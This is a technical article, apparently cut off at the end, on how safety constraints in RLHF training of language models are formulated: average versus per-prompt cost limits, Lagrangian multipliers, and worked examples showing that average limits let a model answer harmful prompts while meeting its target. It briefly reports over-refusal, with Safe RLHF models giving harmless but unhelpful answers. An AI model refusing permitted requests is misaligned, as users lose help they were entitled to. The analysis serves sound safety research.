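# Average and per-prompt safety constraints in language model alignment

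## Safety as a constraint in language model training

Developers often train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping some measure of its harmfulness under a limit, called a safety constraint. The idea comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward while keeping a separate cost under a limit. Applying it to language models requires scores for each response's helpfulness and harmfulness, and a choice of whether the limit applies to the average over all prompts, to each prompt separately, or to every response. A model that meets the limit on average can still answer some prompts unsafely.

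*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system that most later formulations start from. It used a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by present standards, and applied the safety constraint on average across prompts rather than to each prompt.

### Training from human preferences

A language model is a policy π that assigns a probability to every possible response y given a prompt x. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text and then fine-tune it on example answers. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref.

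Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from there. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model R(x,y), learns to give the preferred response the higher score. It does this under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(R(x,y) − R(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

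This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. This is harmless when ranking responses, but it is a problem when setting a limit.

The policy then learns to maximise

E[R(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give two reasons for it: it stops the model from drifting too far, and it guards against over-optimising a reward model that may be wrong. The problem has an exact solution, which Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual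 DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write as

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(R(x,y)/β).

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is small, these factors become extreme and the policy moves far from the reference model. Any response that the reference model could produce still has a nonzero probability, however negative its reward, as long as the reward is finite. Computing this solution over all possible texts is infeasible, so developers approximate it, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

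### Separate scores for help and harm

A single preference score combines two judgements that often conflict, helpfulness and safety. Dai and colleagues give the example of the prompt "How to become a serial killer", with one response that is complete and well organised and another that refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so an annotator who must pick one winner has to settle the trade-off alone. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when asked for a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately. Training with PPO on the single preference made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

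Two datasets from the same group recur in later experiments. The first, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), contains several model responses to each of a set of red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. Annotators first judged each question and answer together, labeling the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, always placing safe responses above unsafe ones on harmlessness. The larger release has 333,963 safety annotations covering 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs and 16,851 prompts, and 55.36% of the material is labeled unsafe. Annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, but on the harmlessness ranking only 60.91% of the time.

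The second dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has more prompts and finer labels than the first. It contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with harm sorted into 19 categories and graded as minor, moderate or severe. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and humans and AI annotated the pairs jointly. In July 2026, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still reported experiments on a 10,000-sample version with Alpaca-7B, the instruction-tuned LLaMA model that Safe RLHF started from. Many results in this field therefore come from small models answering deliberately difficult questions, and their harm rates do not estimate what ordinary users would see.

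### A cost with a fixed zero

The cost model C(x,y) scores harm. Dai and colleagues trained it on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, by minimising

−E[log σ(C(x,y_w) − C(x,y_l))] − E[log σ(s_w·C(x,y_w)) + log σ(s_l·C(x,y_l))].

Here y_w is the more harmful response of a pair and y_l the less harmful one, while s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term is the same ranking loss that trains the reward model. It does not determine where zero falls on the scale, so the second term fixes the zero point.

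To see how, imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula the probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(C(x,y) − 0), or simply σ(C(x,y)). A "harmful" label then counts as a comparison that y won against y₀, and a "harmless" label as one that it lost. Nobody ever has to write y₀ down. If p is the probability that a response is harmful, inverting the formula gives

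C = ln(p/(1 − p)),

the log-odds of harm. The ranking term also pulls on the scores, so this reading is approximate, but it explains the scale. Even odds give a cost of 0. A 1% chance of harm gives about −4.6, and a 0.01% chance gives about −9.2. The scale has no floor: a response that is already almost certainly safe can go on lowering its cost, and the step from 1% to 0.01% counts for as much as the step from 50% to 1%. In the second and third rounds of training Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of the scores, which discourages extreme values without forbidding them.

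Researchers disagree about how well a cost of zero separates safe from unsafe responses. Ji, Hong and colleagues asked people to grade responses for safety and found that zero cost fell between grades 3 and 4, where their scale changes from unsafe to safe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the ranking term can push a safe response's cost above zero merely because annotators compared it with safer ones. They note that k responses to a prompt have k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, and they construct a toy case with five responses in which the comparisons outweigh the labels.

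Their count includes each label only once. The loss in Dai and colleagues' paper includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. When a response's cost is zero, a "harmless" label pushes the cost down with a gradient of magnitude one half, while a comparison with a safer response pushes it up with a smaller gradient. The labels should therefore outweigh the comparisons under this loss, which makes the structural objection much weaker.

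Pandit and colleagues also criticize the Safe RLHF cost model using examples, and this criticism holds up. The model gave a score of 0.70, on the unsafe side, to a reply that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. The reply's vocabulary seems to have raised the score. Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model on labels alone and pass its output through σ, which keeps every cost between 0 and 1, so no response can receive an arbitrarily low cost for being safe. Dai and colleagues had tried using a plain safety classifier for the cost, though with unbounded scores, and found it much less efficient at improving harmlessness than the combined loss.

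### From every response to an average

With both scores in hand, Dai and colleagues first state the goal in its strict form:

maximise E[R(x,y)] subject to C(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy can give.

Dai and colleagues first state a constraint on every response, but they drop it immediately because, they argue, reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of all potential responses to a prompt. Du and colleagues give the same reason for neural networks in general. Training uses only samples, two per prompt in Dai and colleagues' runs, while the policy gives some probability to a vast number of texts that are never sampled. Samples can, however, be used to estimate an average, and the reward objective is already an average.

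So the constraint that Safe RLHF enforces is an expected-cost constraint:

maximise J_R = E[R(x,y)] subject to J_C = E[C(x,y)] + d ≤ 0.

The expectation in J_C runs over all prompts and sampled responses together. The condition requires an average cost of at most −d, so d is a safety margin. Dai and colleagues set d to 0 in their first round and to 3 in the next two. (Pandit and colleagues, among others, write the limit as E[C] ≤ d, which reverses the sign, so a smaller d is stricter.) Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but the control is indirect because the same average cost can occur with many different shares of harmful responses. The mix of prompts also affects how hard the limit is to meet. An average cost of −3 is harder to reach on red-team questions than on cooking questions, and the team changed the proportions of ordinary, safety-related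 and red-team prompts from round to round.

### One multiplier for all prompts

To solve the constrained problem, Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ·J_C(θ),

where θ stands for the parameters of the language model and λ is the multiplier. Training alternates between the two. In the policy step, λ stays fixed and PPO improves the model on a blend of the two scores, with weight 1/(1 + λ) on reward and λ/(1 + λ) on cost. At λ = 1 the two count equally. The team splits the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, and with these weights its total strength works out the same whatever λ is.

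In the multiplier step, the policy stays fixed and λ moves according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·J_C,

with a moving average of recent costs standing in for the true expectation. Take the settings of the second round, where λ starts at 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.04 and the limit on the average cost is −3. If the average cost is −1, the model is two units over the limit, J_C is +2, and λ rises to about 0.52. If the average cost is −5, J_C is −2 and λ falls to about 0.48. Thousands of such small steps raise the weight on safety for as long as the average is too high and relax it afterwards. Because the update works on the logarithm, λ can never become negative, and because λ also appears on the right-hand side, a multiplier that has shrunk close to zero recovers slowly.

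The same λ applies to every prompt, so responses to a question about explosives and a question about holiday plans both receive the combined score R − λC. The update does not record which prompts the excess cost came from. For a fixed λ, the ideal policy follows the formula given earlier, with R − λC in place of R.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) shows that this procedure is sound in theory if at least one policy satisfies the constraint by some margin, because an optimal policy and a finite optimal λ then exist and solve the original problem. The condition is mild, since a model that refuses every doubtful request would usually meet it.

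Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier that Safe RLHF adjusts during training with fixed weights, training models at seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting models less helpful and less harmless than the Safe RLHF model.

Safe RLHF now serves mainly as a baseline. It requires a reward model and a cost model in addition to the language model, and Du and colleagues object to the memory this takes. Wachi and colleagues note that it often produces harmless but unhelpful answers, a form of over-refusal. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still states the problem in Safe RLHF's form, but lists successors that replace its constraint on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

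### Average cost and safety rate

Experiments in this field report both the average cost, which is the mean of C over the sampled responses, and the safety rate, which is the share of responses that a judge calls safe. The judge may be a person, another model, or the cost model itself, in which case a response is safe when C is zero or below. The average reflects how far each response's cost lies from zero, while the safety rate depends only on whether each response is judged safe. If every safe response became slightly safer, the average cost would fall but the safety rate would stay the same. Peng and colleagues therefore plot the average cost and the number of unsafe samples as separate curves.

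Safe RLHF constrains the average cost of a model's responses, but its best-known result is the share of responses that human annotators judged harmful. On the paper's evaluation prompts, that share fell from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after three rounds of training. Red-teaming before the second and third rounds, new preference data and a stricter cost limit all contributed, so the drop cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

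Average costs and safety rates are both hard to compare between papers. An average cost has no unit outside the cost model that produced it, so Dai and colleagues trained a separate "unified" cost model to compare their three rounds on one scale. A safety rate depends on the prompts and the judge. The unified model agreed with the annotators' safe-or-unsafe labels on 85.83% of test responses, so using the sign of its cost to calculate a safety rate misclassifies roughly one response in seven.

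## What can be averaged: prompts, responses, or neither

An average cost combines variation across prompts with variation across a model's responses to the same prompt. A safety constraint can average over both prompts and responses, over responses only, or over neither. It can also limit how often responses are unsafe, regardless of their scores.

### A model with two prompts

A made-up numerical example shows the differences. A model receives two prompts equally often, one benign and one harmful, and can either answer or refuse. The reference model does each with probability 1/2, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1. Answering has a reward of 2 and refusing has a reward of 0. Refusing has a cost of −6 on either prompt. Answering has a cost of −4 on the benign prompt and +4 on the harmful one, so the only unsafe response is answering the harmful prompt. As log-odds of harm, these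 costs correspond to probabilities of about 0.25% for refusing, 1.8% for answering the benign prompt and 98% for answering the harmful one.

Suppose first that training ignores cost. The reward multiplies the reference probability of answering by e² and leaves the probability of refusing unchanged, so after rescaling the model answers both prompts with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The average cost is −4.24 on the benign prompt and +2.81 on the harmful one. The average over both prompts is −0.72, which satisfies a limit of zero, so a developer who enforced only that limit would have no reason to correct the model, even though it answers the harmful prompt 88% of the time.

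### Four constraints and how they relate

With the limit at zero, the four constraints are:

- Expected-cost constraint: E_x E_y[C(x,y)] ≤ 0, where the average runs over prompts x and the policy's responses y.
- Prompt-wise expected constraint: E_y[C(x,y)] ≤ 0 for every prompt x.
- Chance constraint, here in a per-prompt form: P_y(C(x,y) > 0) ≤ α for every prompt x, where α is a small tolerated probability such as 5%.
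- Every-response constraint: C(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy can give.

The every-response constraint implies the other three. If no response has a cost above zero, then no prompt has an average cost above zero, and the probability of an unsafe response is zero. The prompt-wise expected constraint in turn implies the expected-cost constraint, because an average of numbers at or below zero is also at or below zero.

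The reverse implications do not hold. Peng and colleagues call a model "expected safe" if it meets the expected-cost constraint and "critically safe" if it meets the every-response constraint. Their example is a model that gives one response to each of two prompts, at costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model is expected safe, but the response with cost +5 is unsafe. They call this kind of offsetting "safety compensation."

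In their illustration, costs offset each other across prompts, which a prompt-wise expected constraint would rule out. Costs can also offset each other across responses to a single prompt. If the model in the running example answers the harmful prompt with probability p, the average cost on that prompt is −6 + 10p, which stays at or below zero until p exceeds 0.6. The prompt-wise expected constraint therefore permits harmful answers up to 60% of the time, because the refusals' negative costs offset the harmful answers' positive costs.

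The 60% figure is an instance of a general bound. Suppose that no response costs less than −m. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its mean is small. Applied to C + m, it gives

P(C ≥ c) ≤ m/(m + c)

for any prompt whose average cost is at most zero. With m = 6 and c = 4 the bound is 60%. If refusals cost −20 instead of −6, it rises to 83%. A cost model that scores refusals as safer thus allows more harmful answers under the same limit, and a cost model with no floor allows a share as close to 100% as one likes.

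The chance constraint and the prompt-wise expected constraint do not imply each other. A prompt that produces a response of cost +4 with probability 5% and a barely safe response of cost −0.1 otherwise satisfies a 5% chance constraint, but it violates the expected constraint because its average cost is slightly above zero. Conversely, the harmful prompt whose answers are harmful 60% of the time has an acceptable average cost but fails any chance constraint with α below 0.6. At α = 0, the chance constraint becomes the every-response constraint.

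In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) consider fine-tuning an already safe model on new tasks. For each example in a safety dataset, they measure the drop in the model's log-probability of an approved safe response. They show that the average drop can stay under a limit μ while the drop exceeds a threshold τ on a fraction α of examples, provided that ατ is less than μ. The proof constructs a case where the drop is slightly above τ on a fraction α of examples and zero on the others. With μ = 1 and τ = 10, for instance, a drop of 15 on 5% of examples and zero on the rest gives an average of only 0.75.

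The proposition covers losses that are never negative. For these, Markov's inequality caps the fraction above τ at μ/τ, which is 10% in this case, so limiting the average still weakly limits how often losses exceed τ. The average that Entesari and Fazlyab criticise can also include negative losses, since fine-tuning may make some safe responses more likely. Safe RLHF's costs can be negative too. If the average includes negative values, it no longer limits the fraction above τ unless those values have a lower bound.

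Their own chance constraint counts examples across the dataset, so a 5% limit lets a model fail every time on one prompt in twenty. A 5% per-prompt limit lets it fail on every prompt, but only one time in twenty. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, use a per-prompt limit for safety. They require the model to give a refusal with at least a set probability on each unsafe prompt, and with at most another probability on each benign prompt to guard against over-refusal. They object to constraints that need only hold for most inputs, because such constraints treat all violations alike and allow rare ones to be arbitrarily large.

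### The best policy under each constraint

The exact solution for reward alone, π_ref reweighted by exp(R/β), extends to every constraint once a suitable score S(y) replaces the reward. To see why, fix one prompt. The policy should maximise

E_π[S(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The candidate solution is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(S(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(S(y)/β) over all responses.

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm of π\* and rearranging shows that, for any policy π,

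E_π[S(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*).

The term β·ln Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the unique best policy. The remaining step is to find the score S that each constraint requires.

**One multiplier for all prompts.** Under the expected-cost constraint the score is Safe RLHF's combined score, R − λC, so

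π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((R(x,y) − λC(x,y))/β).

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive this policy for that constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* adds that the policy's average cost never increases as λ rises. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A developer can therefore find the best λ by binary search. The best λ is zero if the average cost already meets the limit there, and otherwise it is the value at which the average equals the limit.

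The variance appears because λ can change a policy only on prompts whose responses differ in cost. If every response to a prompt had a cost of +4, the factor exp(−4λ/β) would multiply all their weights and cancel when they are divided by Z. In the running example, the cost of answering is 2 higher than the cost of refusing on the benign prompt and 10 higher on the harmful one, so the log-odds of answering are 2 − 2λ and 2 − 10λ, respectively.

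With a limit of zero, λ stays at zero and the constraint has no effect. To bring harmful answers down to 5%, the developer has to tighten the limit on average cost to about −5.02, which raises λ to 0.494. The log-odds of answering the benign prompt then fall to 1.01, so the model answers it 73% of the time instead of 88%. The extra refusals come from the difference between costs of −4 and −6, which both count as safe.

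Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B with different values of λ and sampled five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts. At λ = 1, the average reward was 2.90 and the average cost was −9.47. At λ = 0.4, the reward rose to 4.26 and the cost to −0.58. With a cost limit of zero, they judged λ = 0.4 the better choice. But the standard deviation of cost at that setting was 16.70, so a substantial share of the responses probably had costs above zero.

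**A multiplier for each prompt.** Under the prompt-wise expected constraint, each prompt becomes a separate problem with its own multiplier λ(x):

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((R(x,y) − λ(x)·C(x,y))/β).

Prompts that already meet the limit have λ(x) = 0, so the constraint doesn't change their policy. In the example, the benign prompt stays at 88%. The harmful prompt needs λ(x) = 0.16, which brings its answers down to the permitted 60%.

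*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar rule during generation, without retraining the model. At each step, the method uses the prompt and the text so far to estimate the final scores that each possible next token would lead to, then calculates multipliers for that step alone. An exact search for the multipliers would be too slow, so the method uses a quadratic approximation around λ = 0.

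The same approximation on the harmful prompt in the example would give a multiplier of 0.27 instead of 0.16, and harmful answers would fall to 34%. The error makes the model safer in this case. But on a prompt that the model already answers less than half the time, the approximation would make the multiplier too small, and the model would exceed its limit.

**A limit on probability.** The chance constraint fits the same pattern, because a probability is also an average: it is the mean of an indicator that equals 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Putting that indicator in place of the cost gives

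π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((R(x,y) − λ(x)·1{C(x,y) > 0})/β).

Relative to safe responses, every unsafe response to a prompt becomes less likely by the same factor, exp(−λ(x)/β), however harmful it is. Safe responses keep their probabilities relative to one another. In the example, a 5% limit requires λ(x) = 4.94 on the harmful prompt and no change on the benign prompt. Training with such constraints is harder than one might expect from this formula, because the indicator jumps from 0 to 1 and so provides no useful gradient.

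**No unsafe responses.** Letting λ(x) grow without limit removes unsafe responses altogether. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, reach the same policy directly by assigning a reward of minus infinity to every unsafe response and leaving the other rewards unchanged:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(R(x,y)/β) if C(x,y) ≤ 0, and π(y|x) = 0 otherwise.

The best policy is thus the reference model with its unsafe responses removed and the remaining ones reweighted by reward alone. It no longer matters how far below zero a safe response scores. In the example, this policy always refuses the harmful prompt and still answers the benign one 88% of the time.

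Kim and colleagues have to assume that the reference model gives safe responses with at least some fixed probability δ on every prompt. Without that assumption, the KL divergence needed to satisfy their constraint can grow without bound. If the reference model's safe responses to a prompt have total probability s, moving all of the policy's probability onto them requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/s), which is 0.69 when s is one half and 13.8 when s is one in a million. If a prompt has no safe response at all, no policy satisfies the constraint. The expected-cost constraint avoids this problem because very safe responses to other prompts can compensate.

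Another policy to compare comes from a penalty on unsafe costs only, rather than from one of the four constraints. It uses a single λ but replaces C with the rectified cost, max(C, 0), so safe responses earn no credit. In the example, only the harmful answer has a rectified cost above zero, and its log-odds become 2 − 4λ. Setting λ to 1.24 brings harmful answers to 5%, as the shared λ of 0.494 did, and leaves the benign prompt at 88%.

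Peng and colleagues rectify each response's cost, replacing negative values with zero, and then average, whereas Pandit and colleagues average first and rectify the result. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample. On the running example, before any constraint takes effect, averaging first gives max(−0.72, 0) = 0, so there is no penalty, while rectifying first gives an average of 1.76. Rectified training has its own complications, which the section on penalising unsafe costs covers.

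The table collects the results for the example.

| Policy | Multiplier | Benign prompt answered | Harmful prompt answered | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost constraint, limit 0 | λ = 0 | 88% | 88% | −0.72 |
| Prompt-wise expected constraint, limit 0 | λ(x) = 0 and 0.16 | 88% | 60% | −2.12 |
| Expected-cost constraint, limit −5.02 | λ = 0.494 | 73% | 5% | −5.02 |
| Chance constraint, α = 5% | λ(x) = 0 and 4.94 | 88% | 5% | −4.87 |
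| Rectified penalty | λ = 1.24 | 88% | 5% | −4.87 |
| Every-response constraint | unlimited on unsafe responses | 88% | 0% | −5.12 |

The chance constraint and the rectified penalty give the same result only because the example has a single unsafe response. With several, the rectified penalty would lower the probability of the more harmful ones more, whereas the chance constraint would treat them all alike.

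All of these formulas assume that a policy can assign any probabilities to each prompt's responses. But a language model computes every probability from one shared set of parameters, so changing its behaviour on one prompt also changes it on others. Hounie and colleagues point out that the problem is then no longer convex, so the best multipliers are not guaranteed to lead to the best policy. A trained model may fall short of the policy the formulas describe.

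### Why the prompt mix matters

The expected-cost constraint depends on which prompts the developer averages over. In the example, the harmful prompt and its costs stay fixed while q, the share of harmful prompts in the training mix, varies. Without the constraint, the average cost is −4.24·(1 − q) + 2.81·q, which crosses zero when q is about 60%. Below that share, the constraint has no effect, and the model answers the harmful prompt 88% of the time. If 80% of the training prompts are harmful, λ rises to 0.11 and the model answers the harmful prompt 71% of the time. If all of them are harmful, it answers 60% of the time.

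Changing the prompt mix therefore has much the same effect as changing the limit, so the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in two rounds may not have been equally strict in both. Hounie and colleagues explain that how well a model satisfies the constraint on an input depends on how difficult the input is and how well the training data represents inputs like it. Rare and difficult prompts contribute little to the average, so a model can fail on them and still meet the limit.

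The mix of prompts can also change after training. A model trained on equal numbers of benign and harmful prompts has an average cost of −0.72 in that setting. If 80% of the prompts users send are harmful, the average rises to +1.40 even though the model hasn't changed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* chooses λ using a small calibration set of prompts, and includes a warning that the choice may be sensitive to differences between those prompts and the ones users send.

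The theory of constrained Markov decision processes, which studies systems that move between states by choosing actions, includes the same result in a more general form. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the starting state. Without constraints, one policy can be best from every starting state, but this is no longer true with a constraint on the average. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states, Left and Right. In Left, staying gives no reward, while moving to Right gives a reward of 1 but counts −1 towards the constraint. The best probability of moving depends on how often the process starts in each state.

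Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that a policy can be robust to every starting distribution if it depends on the starting state, but this requires solving a separate problem for each starting state, which is impractical when there are many. For language models, robustness to every prompt mix leads to the prompt-wise expected constraint. A policy that meets the average limit under every possible prompt mix must meet it on each prompt separately, since a mix can contain only one prompt. Conversely, a policy that meets the limit on each prompt meets it under any mix.

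Chance constraints and every-response constraints also don't depend on the mix of prompts when they apply to each prompt separately. The limit on the harmful prompt in the example is then 60%, 5% or zero, depending on the constraint, whatever the other prompts are. A shared λ on rectified costs also treats a prompt the same way in any mix if the developer fixes λ in advance. If training adjusts λ until the average rectified cost reaches some limit above zero, the treatment of a prompt depends on the mix again.

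### What a single multiplier gains

A clear advantage of the expected-cost constraint is that the policy with a single λ achieves the highest reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, of any policy with the same or lower average cost. Let J be the reward minus the KL penalty. The policy for a given λ maximises J − λ·E[C]. If another policy had a higher J and the same or lower average cost, its J − λ·E[C] would also be higher, which contradicts this.

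λ is the amount of J that the policy gains when the cost limit loosens by one unit. If this gain differed between two prompts, a developer could raise J by loosening the limit where the gain is larger and tightening it by the same amount where the gain is smaller. A single λ means that no such exchange is left to make. For example, the most useful answer to a medical question may carry some risk. An expected-cost constraint lets a model give that answer and offset the risk with slightly more caution on other prompts, whereas a prompt-wise constraint requires it to make up for the risk within that one prompt.

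Tercan and Ozay prove a corresponding inequality for constrained decision processes: the best value under an average constraint is at least the average of the best values when each starting state must meet the constraint on its own. In the running example, with a limit of zero, J is 1.43 under the expected-cost constraint and 1.31 under the prompt-wise expected constraint. The entire difference comes from answering the harmful prompt 88% of the time instead of 60%.

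The guarantee also applies to J, not to reward alone, and the difference can be large. The shared λ of 0.494 answers 73% of benign prompts and 5% of harmful prompts, with an average cost of −5.02. A policy that leaves the benign answer rate at 88% and answers harmful prompts 2% of the time has the same average cost. It is both more helpful and safer, and its average reward is 0.90, compared with 0.78. Its J is lower, at 0.44 compared with 0.48, only because it moves further from the reference model and so incurs a larger KL penalty.

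The efficiency argument is most persuasive when a unit of cost means the same thing on every prompt. Costs measured in log-odds do not have this property. Replacing a benign answer with a refusal lowers the cost by 2 units and the probability of harm by about 1.6 percentage points, while replacing a harmful answer with a refusal lowers them by 10 units and 98 points. Each unit of cost therefore represents about 13 times more harm on the harmful prompt, but a single λ weights all units equally.

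If the cost in the example were the probability of harm itself, a shared λ of about 5.05 would cut harmful answers to 5% and leave benign answers at 87%. Much of the helpfulness lost in the earlier result therefore comes from averaging log-odds rather than from sharing a multiplier. Pandit and colleagues' costs, which lie between 0 and 1, are closer to this case.

A cost that cannot fall below zero also limits how much harm safe responses can offset. If the average of such a cost is at most 0.01, Markov's inequality implies that no more than about 1% of responses can have a cost near 1. But this limit applies to all responses together, so a prompt that makes up 1% of a model's traffic could still receive a harmful answer every time if the responses to all other prompts had costs near zero.

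## Evidence that safe prompts offset unsafe ones

An average limit permits unsafe responses, but training might still remove them. For instance, a model that learns to refuse one harmful question might also start refusing others. Peng and colleagues ran training experiments to test whether safety compensation persists.

### Training a model that already meets the limit

Peng and colleagues started every run from Alpaca-7B but used three different sets of training prompts, on which the model's average cost was above zero, close to zero and below zero. Even on the set with an average below zero, nearly half of the model's responses were unsafe. Since the responses were split about evenly, the safe ones must have been further below zero on average than the unsafe ones were above it.

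On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the same model had an average cost of +6.24, and 56% of its responses were unsafe. The average cost changed sign between the two sets of prompts, while the share of unsafe responses changed much less.

On each set, Peng and colleagues trained the model with Safe RLHF and with their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which penalises only costs above zero. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tracked the average cost and the number of unsafe responses in each batch of 128.

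When the average cost started below zero, Safe RLHF did not make the model safer, and the model still gave many unsafe responses. This happened because the multiplier λ falls while the average is under the limit, so training puts more weight on reward. RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses on the same prompts. The runs that started close to the limit had consistent results.

When the average cost starts above the limit, λ rises and pushes Safe RLHF to lower costs. That pressure eases once the average reaches the limit, however many responses are still unsafe. In the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each Safe RLHF batch were unsafe, compared with only a few for RePO. Peng and colleagues do not say which starting point the one-third figure refers to.

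The RePO paper treats the comparison as a test of rectification alone, but the two methods differ in other ways. RePO's weight on unsafe costs can only rise during training, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier can also fall. RePO's listed settings for Alpaca-7B also scale the reward signal down to a tenth and leave the cost signal unchanged. Some of the gap may therefore come from a heavier overall weight on safety. Safe RLHF's failure to improve a model that already meets its limit does not depend on this comparison, because the algorithm is expected to behave that way.

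The experiment cannot show how common the effect is in practice, because Peng and colleagues chose prompts to create the starting conditions. They used the same cost model to provide the training signal and to count unsafe responses, so the counts include the model's errors.

### Weak spots in particular categories of harm

In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025), Tran, Wachi and colleagues tested four finished models that had all started from the same Alpaca-7B model. Three were the models that Dai and colleagues released, one from each round of Safe RLHF. Wachi and colleagues had trained the fourth with their stepwise method, which aims first for helpfulness and then for safety.

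The test used SALAD-Bench, a collection of red-team prompts sorted into categories of harm. Tran and colleagues drew 68 prompts from each of its 66 categories, 4,488 in all, and used a safety classifier, MD-Judge, to estimate the probability that each response was safe. They counted a response as safe if that probability was at least one half, and scored each category by the share of its responses counted as safe.

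Training had improved overall safety, but most of the models were still weak in specific categories, most significantly adult content. A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, gave consistent results. Only the second-round Safe RLHF model was adequately safe in every category, and it was less helpful than the Alpaca-7B model it started from.

An overall safety score can easily hide a weakness in one category, which Tran and colleagues call a "masking effect." With 66 categories of equal size, a model that answered every prompt in one category unsafely and every other prompt safely would score 98.5% overall.

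These results are consistent with safety compensation but do not prove that it caused the weak categories. Tran and colleagues looked for other explanations in the starting model and the training data. The starting model was not especially bad at handling adult content, and the preference data had about as many examples of it as of other categories. Those examples were not especially poor either, since MD-Judge agreed with the human ranking about as often as in other categories. Tran and colleagues suggest that some categories may be harder to align than others, and that training on one category may affect another.

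The second and third rounds of Safe RLHF used the same average limit, but only the second-round model was adequately safe throughout. Changes to the prompts and preference data between those rounds may explain the difference.

### Would a tighter limit remove the effect?

A developer might accept this evidence and respond by lowering the limit on average cost. Peng and colleagues' experiment does not test that option, since every threshold they report for its runs is zero.

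The earlier bound from Markov's inequality shows what a tighter limit can guarantee. If the average cost must be at most −d and no response costs less than −m, the bound becomes

P(C ≥ c) ≤ (m − d)/(m + c).

With m = 6 and c = 4, the bound falls from 60% at d = 0 to 30% at d = 3 and 5% at d = 5.5. If the safest responses cost −20 instead of −6, the bound at d = 3 is 71%, and lowering it to 5% requires d = 18.8. For a low bound, the limit has to be close to the lowest possible cost, which leaves little room for useful answers whose costs are merely acceptable. In the two-prompt example, tightening the limit enough to cut harmful answers to 5% also cut benign answers from 88% to 73%.

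If costs have no lower bound, keeping the average cost below a threshold d does not limit the share of unsafe responses, whatever the value of d. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the released Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.50, yet 9.4% of its responses were unsafe.

Hounie and colleagues directly tested tighter average limits on two tasks. One was unrelated to safety but had the same structure. A model scored passages for their relevance to a search query, and its training objective favoured short passages. The constraint required the relevant passage to outscore each of nine irrelevant ones by a set margin. They measured how far each held-out example was from meeting this requirement, with positive values for violations.

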